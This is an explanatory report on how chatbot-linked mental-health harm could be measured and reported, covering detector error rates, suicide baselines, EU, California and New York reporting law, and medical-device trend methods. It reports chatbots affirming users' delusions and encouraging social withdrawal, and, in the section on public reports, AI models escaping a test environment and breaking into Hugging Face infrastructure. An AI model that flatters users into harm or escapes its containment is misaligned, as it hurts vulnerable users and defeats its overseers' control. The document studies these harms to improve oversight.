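The table keeps the sensitivity at 90% and applies the correction to OpenAI's two levels, assuming they are raw shares of flagged users.

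| Specificity | True share if 0.07% are flagged | True share if 0.15% are flagged | People among 800 million, for 0.15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.08% | 0.17% | 1.3 million |
| 99.99% | 0.07% | 0.16% | 1.2 million |
| 99.95% | 0.02% | 0.11% | 890,000 |
| 99.9% | impossible | 0.06% | 440,000 |
| 99.85% | impossible | 0 | 0 |

A drop in specificity from 99.9% to 99.85% removes 440,000 people from the estimate. At the top of the table, where there are hardly any false alarms, the correction raises the estimate above the flagged share because the detector still misses one case in ten.

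The cells marked "impossible" are those where false alarms alone would exceed the 0.07% of users flagged. At 99.9% specificity, for example, false alarms would come to about 0.1% of users. So if 0.07% is a raw count, OpenAI's detector for psychosis and mania must have a specificity of at least about 99.93%, and the 6% precision in the earlier table can't apply to it. But if its specificity were just above that minimum, nearly all the flags would still be wrong. OpenAI's post gives no sensitivity, specificity or precision for the estimates, and doesn't specify whether the company had already corrected them for detection errors.

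To measure specificity directly, the provider would have to read many healthy users' conversations. Among 10,000 healthy users, a specificity of 99.9% gives about 10 false alarms and 99.85% gives about 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The provider would need closer to 100,000 healthy users to tell the two apart.

Checking the flags themselves takes much less work. Clinicians could read the chats of a random sample of 1,000 flagged users and judge how many are real cases. If they confirmed a third, and 0.15% of all users were flagged, then about 0.05% of users would be correctly flagged. Dividing by the 90% sensitivity to account for missed cases gives 0.056%, the same answer as the formula at 99.9% specificity. The estimate would still depend on which clinicians read the chats.

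Sensitivity is harder to measure because missed cases are scattered among users whom nobody has a reason to check. In this example, clinicians would have to read the chats of about 18,000 unflagged users to find one missed case. A provider can concentrate on users who scored just below the detector's threshold, but this won't find people like Maya if the detector doesn't recognise their kind of trouble at all.

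### Messages, conversations, people, weeks and years

OpenAI's figure of 0.15% describes a single week. If the same people show suicidal signs every week, then 0.15% of users do so over a year. If each week is an independent draw, in which everyone has the same 0.15% chance regardless of the past, the yearly share is:

1 − (1 − 0.0015)⁵² ≈ 7.5%

With a constant 800 million users, that is the difference between 1.2 million and 60 million people. Both extremes are unrealistic, since some people have suicidal thoughts for years and others have one terrible week. For cases in between, a simple approximation is enough:

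yearly share ≈ weekly share × 52 ÷ average number of weeks with signs per affected person

If affected people show signs in eight weeks of the year on average, about 1% of users, or 8 million people, are affected in a year. OpenAI could find the yearly figure by counting the distinct accounts its system flags in a year, though it would count people with several accounts more than once.

In a yearly count, false alarms accumulate faster than real cases. Suppose 0.056% of users show signs of harm all year, and the detector wrongly flags a random 0.1% of the others each week. In any one week, about a third of the flags are correct. Over the year, however, the detector wrongly flags about 5% of all users at least once, so only about 1% of flagged users are real cases. That share would be higher if the same novelists and role-players kept setting off the detector. Counting only users flagged in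 several different weeks would remove many of the random errors but would miss short crises.

False alarms also add up when a detector checks single messages but the provider counts people. A detector with 99.9% specificity per message would wrongly flag nearly 10% of users who send 100 messages in a week, assuming its errors are independent. Keeping that to one user in 1,000 would require about 99.999% specificity per message.

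Anthropic's rates are per conversation, so they don't show how many people are affected. Suppose every user has ten conversations a week, and one in 1,300 conversations has severe potential to distort beliefs. If all of those conversations come from users whose every conversation is like that, one user in 1,300 is affected that week. If each comes from a different user, one in 130 is affected.

Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, at Claude's rates, would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. Because this figure counts conversations, it could represent 76,000 different people each day or a much smaller group returning daily. The smaller group would probably be more worrying for accumulated harm. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss such patterns, and it suggests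 studying them at the user level.

A count of people who show signs also includes existing cases, so a rise in new cases can be hard to see in it. If 0.15% of users show signs every week, an update that caused 10,000 new crises among 800 million users would raise the share by about 0.001 percentage points, too little to notice after rounding. To detect the effect of an update, a provider should therefore count incidence, meaning the users who show signs after, say, six months without any.

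### Deaths that would happen without any chatbot

When a product has hundreds of millions of users, some of them will die by suicide in any week for reasons unrelated to it. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 8.9 in every 100,000 people worldwide died by suicide in 2021, the latest year its estimates cover (International Association for Suicide Prevention, *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts*, 2025). At this rate, 100 million people would have about 8,900 suicides a year, or 170 a week, even if chatbots had no effect.

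The expected number of suicides depends heavily on who the users are. Regional rates run from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa, according to Global Issues' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025), so 100 million users could have from 4,000 to 11,500 expected deaths. The rate is 12.3 for men and 5.6 for women. Age also matters, since 56% of suicides occur before age 50, according to WHO's *Suicide worldwide in 2021*. The rate of 8.9 assumes a standard mix of ages, including young children, who rarely die by suicide or have accounts.

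At the global rate, ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would have about 80,000 suicides a year. The few dozen lawsuits in California therefore can't show that users die by suicide more often than other people. They can't rule it out either, because many deaths may never be linked to a chatbot. Evidence that a chatbot contributed to a particular death has to come from the transcript and the person's history.

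Counts of suicidal messages cannot replace counts of deaths. OpenAI's 0.15% figure implies that among 100 million users, 150,000 show explicit signs each week, while about 170 would be expected to die by suicide. Even if everyone who died had shown such signs that week, fewer than one in 800 of those showing signs would have died. A chatbot could double the risk of death while barely changing the number of people who show signs.

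### What comparison would reveal an excess

The simplest method is to compare deaths among users with the number expected among similar people who don't use a chatbot. Suppose researchers linked 100 million accounts to death records and found 9,800 suicides instead of the expected 8,900. Chance alone would rarely change the count by more than about 200, so an excess of 900 would need another explanation.

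The makeup of the group might explain the apparent excess. If the users were 60% men and the researchers had assumed 50%, the expected number would be about 670 too low, which would account for most of the excess. Researchers can correct for age, sex and country fairly easily, but correcting for depression, loneliness or a recent divorce is much harder. A fair comparison group would need people with similar psychiatric histories and similar recent troubles.

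Random assignment avoids this problem. If a provider gave a new safeguard to a random half of 100 million users and kept the old version for the other half for a year, it would expect about 4,450 deaths in each group. A difference of about 190 deaths, or 4%, would be hard to attribute to chance. With one million users in each group, it would expect about 89 deaths in each, and the difference would have to reach nearly 30% to be as hard to attribute to chance.

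Either comparison needs reliable death records and the users' consent to link them. According to WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*, only 86 of the 183 countries with WHO estimates have death registration good enough to use directly. Officials also often record suicides as accidents or as deaths of undetermined intent. In a randomised comparison, such errors would affect both groups about equally, so they could hide a difference but would be unlikely to create a false one. In a comparison between users and non-users in different countries, they could easily hide a real difference or create a false one.

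National suicide rates can't reliably show whether chatbots cause deaths. ChatGPT's weekly users are about a ninth of the world's population. If ChatGPT raised their suicide risk by 10%, the global rate would rise by about 1%, or 0.1 deaths per 100,000. The global rate fell by that much between 2019 and 2021, from 9.0 to 8.9, before ChatGPT existed. A steady national rate therefore doesn't rule out thousands of extra deaths, and a rising one can't be attributed to chatbots without comparing users with non-users. All these methods also measure a net effect, so they would show no excess if a chatbot prevented as many deaths as it caused.

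Governments try to record suicides, but much of the world has no comparable records of suicide attempts, which are far more common. The WHO estimates that there may be more than 20 attempts for every adult who dies by suicide. There is no register of lost friendships. To find out whether cases like Maya's are more common among chatbot users, researchers would have to ask users and similar people who don't use a chatbot the same questions several times over a year.

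## What must be reported as a serious incident under current law?

No law in the European Union, California or New York treats harm that builds up over many conversations as a separate kind of incident. In the EU, developers of the most capable models must report deaths and serious harm to health that their models helped cause, however long the harm took to develop. California will require companies that run companion chatbots to report how often they refer users to crisis services, but not what happened to those users. Nobody would have to report Maya's case unless her withdrawal became a serious illness.

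Mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI is new. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required it, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

### The EU definition and deadlines

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of the following:

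- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Most of the chatbot harms in the case reports and lawsuits would have to qualify under the first item. The definition doesn't specify how quickly the harm must follow, so a death after two months of conversation isn't excluded.

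Article 73 contains the main reporting duty. The provider, meaning the company that develops a system and places it on the market, must tell the national authority as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and a serious incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which gives the text as amended this year, shows that the deadlines have not changed. The provider has at most 15 days from becoming aware of a serious incident, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" of EU law. It can send an incomplete report and complete it later.

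The provider must then investigate. It must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. This could matter for chatbots, because a company whose model had encouraged a delusion would want to change the model quickly, and the new version might no longer produce the same replies.

The deadlines run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident, so a provider can meet them even when the harm builds up slowly. Finding out about the incident is harder. Sophie Rottenberg's family found her conversations with ChatGPT months after her death. If Article 73 had applied to her case, OpenAI's ten-day reporting period would have started only when the company learned that she had died.

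### What counts as harm, and what counts as its cause

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation on how to interpret Article 73. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none seems to have appeared. The Latvian central bank's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, which includes the dates that the EU adopted in July 2026, still lists the guidance as a draft. The Commission could therefore still change any of the details below.

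The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* takes its examples of serious harm to health from guidance on medical devices. They include life-threatening illness, a condition that requires a hospital stay, and "serious psychological disease", meaning one that keeps a person from significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning.

This test would probably cover the hospital admissions and suicides reported to the Human Line Project. It would leave out most reports of social isolation, the most common outcome, because isolation is not a disease. Lost jobs and homes would count only as evidence that an illness was serious. Seeing people is a significant life activity, and Maya has stopped doing it, but her case would count only if a doctor found that she had a disease such as depression.

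Under the draft, an incident causes a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. Indirect causes also count. In one example, an AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low-risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify.

The words "in its concrete form" may help when the user was already ill, as most of the Vanderbilt patients apparently were. If a man with a long-standing psychotic illness goes into hospital in March after a chatbot has confirmed his delusions for weeks, the provider still has to ask whether he would have needed hospital care in March without the chatbot.

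The test is harder to apply to accumulated harm because the result depends on what counts as the "incident". Removing any one of the fifty replies that supported Maya's withdrawal would probably have changed nothing, so if the incident is a single reply, none of them caused the harm. If the incident is the whole two months of conversation, the chatbot may well have caused it.

The AI Act doesn't define "incident". The draft describes it as an unplanned deviation in performance and gives examples such as misclassification, downtime and unexpected behaviour. A chatbot that is consistently warm and agreeable, as its developer intended, doesn't clearly fit that description.

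The OECD's definition, which the draft quotes in a footnote, avoids both problems. It covers an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Two months of conversations are a series of events, and they are also use, so the system need not have malfunctioned. The draft is meant to align reporting with the OECD's framework wherever possible, and this gives some support for reading the Act in the same way. But a footnote in a draft is weak authority, and a company that didn't want to report could point out that lawmakers left these words out of Article 3(49).

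Some harm fails the causation test even on the broader reading. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's users would go into hospital with psychosis in a year anyway, and the chatbot raises the number to 120. It has caused 20 admissions, but nobody can tell which. The chance that the chatbot was responsible for any one patient's admission is about 17%, well below "probably", so the provider could conclude in all 120 cases that it had nothing to report. Article 73 itself requires only a "reasonable likelihood" of a link, which might be a lower standard, but neither the Act nor the draft gives a number.

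The draft treats a system as the cause of harm only if people used it for its intended purpose or misused it in a way the provider could reasonably foresee. A provider might argue that its chatbot was never meant to be a therapist or a companion. That argument would be weak for OpenAI, which could hardly call emotional attachment to ChatGPT unexpected after publishing an estimate of how many users show heightened levels of it.

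Article 73's rule on widespread infringements comes closest to covering harm added up across many people. Widespread infringements are breaches of EU law that harm people's collective interests in several countries, and the draft names public health as one such interest. But under the draft, a provider must report a widespread infringement only if it is also a serious incident. A provider would probably not have to report a small worsening in the health of a million users, even though one stated aim of Article 73 is to help authorities spot "potentially harmful patterns" early.

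### Why Article 73 misses most chatbots

Article 73 applies only to high-risk AI systems. According to Latvijas Banka, the listed high-risk uses are in policing, the courts, migration, schools, jobs, essential services, critical infrastructure and biometrics. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as scoring exams and sorting job applications. The list does not include companionship or general conversation, so ChatGPT and Replika are not high-risk merely because people confide in them.

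A few chatbots might qualify in other ways:

- Emotion recognition is a listed use, but the Act's definition requires biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A chatbot that infers sadness from typed words would not meet it, whereas a voice mode designed to read emotion from a user's tone might.
- A talking toy could qualify if it is the kind of toy that needs outside approval before sale. The draft guidance confirms that providers of high-risk AI in toys have to report under Article 73.
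- A therapy chatbot may be a medical device, and many devices with AI are high-risk. But for these, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. The manufacturer reports deaths and injuries under medical-device law, which also requires reports of rising trends in less serious events.

The start date is also not entirely clear. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment moved the main duties for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products to 2 August 2028.

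The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in the ninth chapter, which follows the general start date of 2 August 2026, so read literally, the reporting duty already applies. But the postponed Section 1 contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, and until those rules apply, there is arguably no high-risk system to report on. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, takes this view and gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the start dates for incident reporting too. Most companies will probably read the law the same way, although the bank's summary doesn't bind a court.

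Even after those dates, a high-risk system that was already on the market is covered only once its design changes significantly. Most chatbots would probably lose this exemption quickly because providers update them so often, but it is debatable which updates count as significant under the Act.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. If the same company develops both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it reports to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The same applies to AI built into very large online platforms. A small company with a companion app based on someone else's model would normally report to a national authority. Reports about two products that run on the same model could therefore go to different regulators at first. The Act requires national authorities to notify the Commission of any serious incident immediately, so the Commission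 should receive both.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned harmful manipulation and the harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities by any chatbot. A chatbot designed to keep lonely people talking by isolating them could break these rules, but the company would not have to report the breach under Article 73 unless its system was high-risk.

### Article 55 and the most capable models

Article 55 matters more for ordinary chatbots because it applies to models, whatever people use them for. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The models behind the leading chatbots generally qualify. Their providers must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

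This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when it took effect. GPT-4o, the chatbot in most of the conversations in the chat-log study, is one of these older models. Many of the best-documented cases therefore happened before the duty applied or involve models whose providers have extra time to comply.

Article 55 sets no deadline in days, and the definition in Article 3(49) refers to AI systems, not models. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, supplies more detail. It sets out commitments that a provider can follow to show that it complies with the Act. Commitment 9 covers serious incidents and suits slow harm much better than Article 73 does.

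Suppose the student in Østergaard's case report became ill today, using a new model from a company that had signed the Code. Over eight weeks, the chatbot supports his belief that he can predict the stock market, and he enters a psychiatric ward.

The Code expressly includes serious harm to a person's mental health, so his illness could qualify. A suspicion "with reasonable likelihood" that the model was involved, even indirectly, is enough, and the company doesn't need proof. The company has 15 days from the day it becomes aware of that involvement to send a first report, or 10 if the user has died.

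The first report must include the incident's start and end dates, or the best approximations, along with the harm, the person affected, the model, and "the chain of events" that led to the harm. These requirements imply that an incident can last for some time, so the Code fits gradual harm better than a definition based on a malfunction does. The company could enter the week in which the student's belief first appeared as the start and his admission to the ward as the end.

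After that, the company must update its report at least every four weeks until it has taken corrective measures, and send a final report within 60 days of doing so. The final report must analyse the root cause, including the model's outputs and the user's inputs. It must also include any patterns from post-market monitoring, which is the provider's tracking of a product after release, that could reasonably be connected to the incident. The Code gives the example of data on near misses, situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not.

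Near-miss data could be very useful here. If the company ran a cumulative sum on every account, it could tell the AI Office how many other users had a similar rise in flags at the same time. But it is required to provide such data only as part of a serious incident report. If 5,000 users set off the alarm but the company knew of nobody who had come to serious harm, it would have nothing to report under Commitment 9.

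Joint reports are limited in a similar way. If several similar serious incidents occur within the deadline, the company may include them all in its report on the first one. A single report to the AI Office could therefore cover ten psychiatric admissions in two weeks, which would make a common cause easier to notice. But each incident has to be serious enough to report by itself, so ten cases like Maya's don't add up to one serious incident.

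Under the Code, companies search their own data for incidents and review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They also make it easier for users and other companies to report incidents. A signatory could therefore have to report a death it knew about only from a newspaper or a lawsuit. These outside sources partly make up for the fact that logs rarely show outcomes, but a breakdown that never reached the press or a court could still go unnoticed.

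Samwald and colleagues also note that information about the lead-up to an incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of it. Under the Code, companies therefore track relevant information before anything serious happens and keep incident records for at least five years. OpenAI, however, normally keeps deleted chats for no more than 30 days. If a user cleared his history two months before his family complained, the company might be unable to reconstruct the chain of events. The Code lets a company record that it lacks some of the information.

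The better reading of the Code is that a serious case involving one person is reportable. Commitment 9 refers to harm to "a person's health", in the singular, and the Code lists public mental health among the risks that companies must consider. A company could argue that one person's psychosis is not a systemic risk, which means a large effect on society. That argument has some support, since the Code's general aim is to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the level of detail in reports should depend on how severe the incident is.

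How the Code applies outside the EU is less certain. Commitment 9 sets no geographical limit, but it also doesn't expressly require companies to report a death in California. Most of the known lawsuits are American, so if companies report only European cases, the AI Office will miss much of the early evidence.

### Who signed the Code, and what companies have reported

The code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Meta declined to sign. Companies that haven't signed are still bound by Article 55 if their models are capable enough, but they must show compliance another way. The maker of a companion app that runs on another company's model usually has no duty under Article 55, because it doesn't provide the model.

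The reports that have become public concern security rather than conversations. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026). Bastians and Herbosch consider the incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be.

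Other cases support the warning. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) makes a similar point about an incident involving a German wiki, which was not a kind of event for which the Code sets deadlines.

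Companies and regulators can disagree about whether a break-in with a known date and victim must be reported, and they will probably disagree more about a user who slowly became ill. The AI Office treats the reports as confidential, so the public can't check whether companies are reporting such cases.

### California's yearly count of crisis referrals

California's SB 243, which the Governor had signed by 13 October 2025, applies more directly to these chatbots (Governor of California, 2025). It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. Bots used only for customer service are exempt. A general assistant such as ChatGPT could fall within the definition, since many people use it as a companion.

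An operator, meaning a company that offers a companion chatbot in California, must have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. It must also remind users it knows to be minors every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human, as EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* explains. The reminder rule addresses long sessions, but it would not help someone like Maya, an adult who chats for an hour each evening.

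From 1 July 2027, operators must also report once a year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report must give the number of crisis referrals the operator issued in the previous calendar year and describe its protocols for suicidal thoughts. The reports must not contain personal information about users. The office will publish data from them on its website.

The number of referrals is a poor measure of harm. A total of 10,000 could mean that 10,000 people each received one referral or that 200 people each received 50. The total would also rise if an operator improved its detector and fall if its chatbot began to miss people in crisis, so a company with a worse product could report a lower total.

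OpenAI has said that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. If each of those messages had counted as a referral, they would have added more than 100 to the yearly total, but his death would not have been counted. The total would also leave out Maya and most of Allan Brooks's month of delusions, because the law counts only referrals to crisis services.

Earlier drafts of SB 243 would have required operators to count outcomes as well, but lawmakers removed this requirement before the bill passed. Those counts would have been very incomplete, but the law could still have required operators to report how many different people received a referral and how many received more than one. Operators could calculate both figures from their own records and publish them without identifying anyone.

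People can also enforce the law by suing, which may reveal more about individual cases. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a person who suffers an injury because an operator broke the law can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. Such a lawsuit could bring together chat logs and medical records, but only for the few people who sue.

### Bills that would have gone further

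Another California bill, AB 1988, would require operators to act on a short series of messages instead of a single one. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), the chatbot would have to pause the conversation and direct the user to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline after two "credible crisis expressions" within 72 hours. Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services sponsors the bill, and the board's staff recommended supporting it.

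Like other rules that set a fixed count within a time window, this one could miss a slow decline. Someone could mention suicide every four days for two months, about 15 times in all, without triggering the pause. The rule also requires an intervention but not a report, so regulators wouldn't necessarily learn how often the pause was used.

FastDemocracy's *AB 1988* (2026) records that the bill went to the suspense file of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee on 6 May 2026, with a hearing scheduled for 14 May. The suspense file holds bills that would cost the state money until the committee decides which may proceed, and many go no further. The outcome of AB 1988 is unconfirmed, so readers would need to check that the governor signed it before relying on it as law. The same is true of AB 2023 and SB 1119, two other California bills from 2026.

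### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report incidents, but it was written for dangers very different from harm that builds up over weeks of conversation. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

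The definition of a critical safety incident covers four situations. Two of them, stealing or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and losing control of a model, count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The other two are harm from a "catastrophic risk" and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few specific things, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in a year, the deaths would exceed the threshold, but they would be separate incidents, and the chatbot would have done none of the listed things. Mental illness without bodily injury is even further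 from the definition.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also focuses on catastrophic harm from the most advanced models. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and is due to take effect in January 2027. Like SB 53, it is very unlikely to cover a user who becomes ill after weeks of conversation.

Even some security incidents can fall outside the reporting requirements. After the Hugging Face break-in, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) called for better requirements to share information.

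### The laws compared

| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Does a weeks-long harm fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, in practice from December 2027 or August 2028 | Death, serious harm to health or another listed harm, with at least a reasonable likelihood of a causal link | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Possibly, but few chatbots are high-risk |
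| EU AI Act, Article 55, with Commitment 9 of the Code | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to physical or mental health, among other harms, if the model's involvement is at least reasonably likely | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 10 days for a death and 15 for harm to health under the Code | Yes, if the harm is serious and the provider learns of it |
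| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | No incident needed; operators report their total number of crisis referrals | Yearly, from 1 July 2027 | Only as referrals, without the number of people or what happened to them |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | A critical safety incident, such as harm from a catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | No |
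| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of the most advanced models, from January 2027 | A safety incident linked to catastrophic harm | 72 hours | Very unlikely |

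## How do medicine and device regulators detect harm that shows only in the total?

Medicine and device regulators compare rates to find harm that no single case would reveal. In the EU, the manufacturer of a medical device must report a significant rise in minor incidents even if none of them would need a report by itself. Drug regulators check whether people report a side effect unusually often for one medicine compared with others. Both methods work best with a stable product and a reliable count of users, and chatbots often lack both.

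### Two kinds of report for medical devices

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation, contains two separate reporting duties. Under Article 87, a manufacturer must report each serious incident that it is at least "reasonably possible" the device caused. The deadline is 15 days after the manufacturer learns of the incident, or 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. A manufacturer that isn't sure whether an incident is reportable must still report it.

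Article 88 requires the manufacturer to send a trend report when there is a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects. This applies only if the increase could also change the balance between the device's benefits and risks, and lead to a risk that the benefits don't justify.

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the EU's member states, gives examples in its draft guide, *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025). An adhesive patch might start to cause more skin rashes than before, or minor eye irritation from another device might progress to scratched corneas. Both could require a trend report, the first because the harm is more frequent and the second because it is more severe.

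The AI Act borrows much of its serious-incident wording from the device rules but has no equivalent of the trend report. Suppose a company sold a chatbot as a medical device for depression, and more and more of its users withdrew from their friends as Maya did. Under Article 88 of the device rules, the company might have to report the increase even if no single user's withdrawal was a serious incident. The chatbot wouldn't need to malfunction, because the MDCG draft counts undesirable side effects as incidents.

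A weakness of the two-part design is that a manufacturer could file fewer individual reports by listing more side effects as expected. Article 87 exempts expected side effects from individual reports if the manufacturer has documented them in the product information and estimated how often they occur. However, the draft guide adds that these side effects must be acceptable given the device's benefits.

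### How a manufacturer decides what counts as a rise

A manufacturer has to choose its statistical method and observation period in advance and write them into its surveillance plan. This makes it harder to explain away an increase later by choosing a more convenient comparison.

More detailed instructions come from GHTF's *Global Guidance for Adverse Event Reporting for Medical Devices* (2006), by a task force of regulators and manufacturers. For each period, the manufacturer divides the number of events by the number of products in use:

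incidence = events ÷ products in use

It compares the result with a baseline, which is the rate it normally expects, and a threshold, which is the top of the normal range. The baseline can come from past sales, similar products, risk analysis or published research.

In an invented example, a company sells 100,000 patches a month and expects 50 rashes, a baseline rate of 0.05%. It sets the threshold at 0.065%, which chance alone would exceed in fewer than one month in 50. Under its plan, the company must report after three months in a row above the threshold.

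| Month | Patches in use | Rashes | Incidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 52 | 0.052% |
| 2 | 110,000 | 60 | 0.055% |
| 3 | 120,000 | 84 | 0.070% |
| 4 | 120,000 | 90 | 0.075% |
| 5 | 130,000 | 104 | 0.080% |

The company would identify a trend at the end of month 5. The number of rashes has doubled, partly because sales grew, and the rate has risen by about half. The company would still need to consider whether the extra rashes change the balance of benefit and risk. Under the MDCG draft, it would also investigate possible causes before filing the report, and it would count events worldwide, not only in Europe.

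GHTF suggests looking for an increase that lasts one to three months for products that sell in large numbers and three to six months for others. A sudden large jump calls for an immediate report, even if the observation period hasn't ended.

The manufacturer chooses the threshold and has an interest in choosing a high one. According to GHTF, authorities can ask it to justify its method, and under Article 88 they can assess a trend report themselves and require action. But if the threshold is too high, they may never receive a report.

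A new kind of harm has no baseline, so GHTF recommends that manufacturers report each event individually until they have enough data to establish one. This would probably apply to delusional spirals, since nobody knows how often they normally occur.

### Finding a signal in voluntary reports about drugs

Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects to drug regulators, who often don't know how many people have taken a medicine. Regulators therefore use software to find side effects that make up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug, compared with reports about other drugs. The usual measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR).

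Suppose a regulator kept a similar database for consumer software and received these reports:

| | Mention delusions | Don't mention delusions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All other products | 30 | 1,470 | 1,500 |

Delusions appear in 20 of the 200 reports about product A, or 10%, and in 30 of the 1,500 reports about other products, or 2%:

PRR = (20 ÷ 200) ÷ (30 ÷ 1,500) = 0.10 ÷ 0.02 = 5

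If product A had the same share as the others, about 4 of its reports would mention delusions, so 20 is about five times the expected number.

Under a common rule, a result is worth investigating if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least 3 reports, and the chi-square statistic is at least 4, according to Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*. Chi-square measures how far the counts differ from what chance would predict, and 4 is roughly the usual cutoff for statistical significance. Product A passes, with a chi-square of about 37. Researchers still use these criteria, sometimes with others. For example, *Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists* (2026) accepted a signal only if four methods agreed on it.

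The PRR doesn't measure risk, because its formula doesn't include the number of users. The same 20 reports could come from 10,000 users or 100 million. The ratio can also change even if the harm stays the same. If 200 people complained about product A's billing, delusions would make up 20 of 400 reports and the PRR would halve to 2.5. If a news story prompted another 20 people to report old delusions, the PRR would rise from 5 to about 9.

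The choice of comparison products matters just as much. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) explains that the method assumes a varied database in which most products don't cause the side effect being studied. If a regulator compared chatbots only with one another, and all of them reinforced delusions equally often, every chatbot would have a PRR of 1. The 185 reports to the Human Line Project would be even less suitable because people sent them specifically to describe harm, so they include no ordinary complaints for comparison.

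The European Medicines Agency prefers to limit false alarms by requiring more reports rather than a higher ratio, because requiring a high ratio could hide a side effect that raises risk only moderately.

A high PRR is therefore a reason to read the reports, but it does not by itself establish anything about the product. Cutroneo and colleagues warn that many published studies skip reading the reports and treat the ratio as proof of cause or as a measure of how common a side effect is. Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024) note in *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* that such misreadings cause unjustified alarm and make true signals harder to find.

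### Missing reports and sudden surges

Most drug side effects never reach a regulator. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies that estimated what share of side effects went unreported. The median estimate was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Across that range, 100 reports could represent from about 560 to 5,000 cases. With drugs, doctors often know what their patients are taking and have an official place to report problems, so under-reporting of chatbot harm is probably at least as bad.

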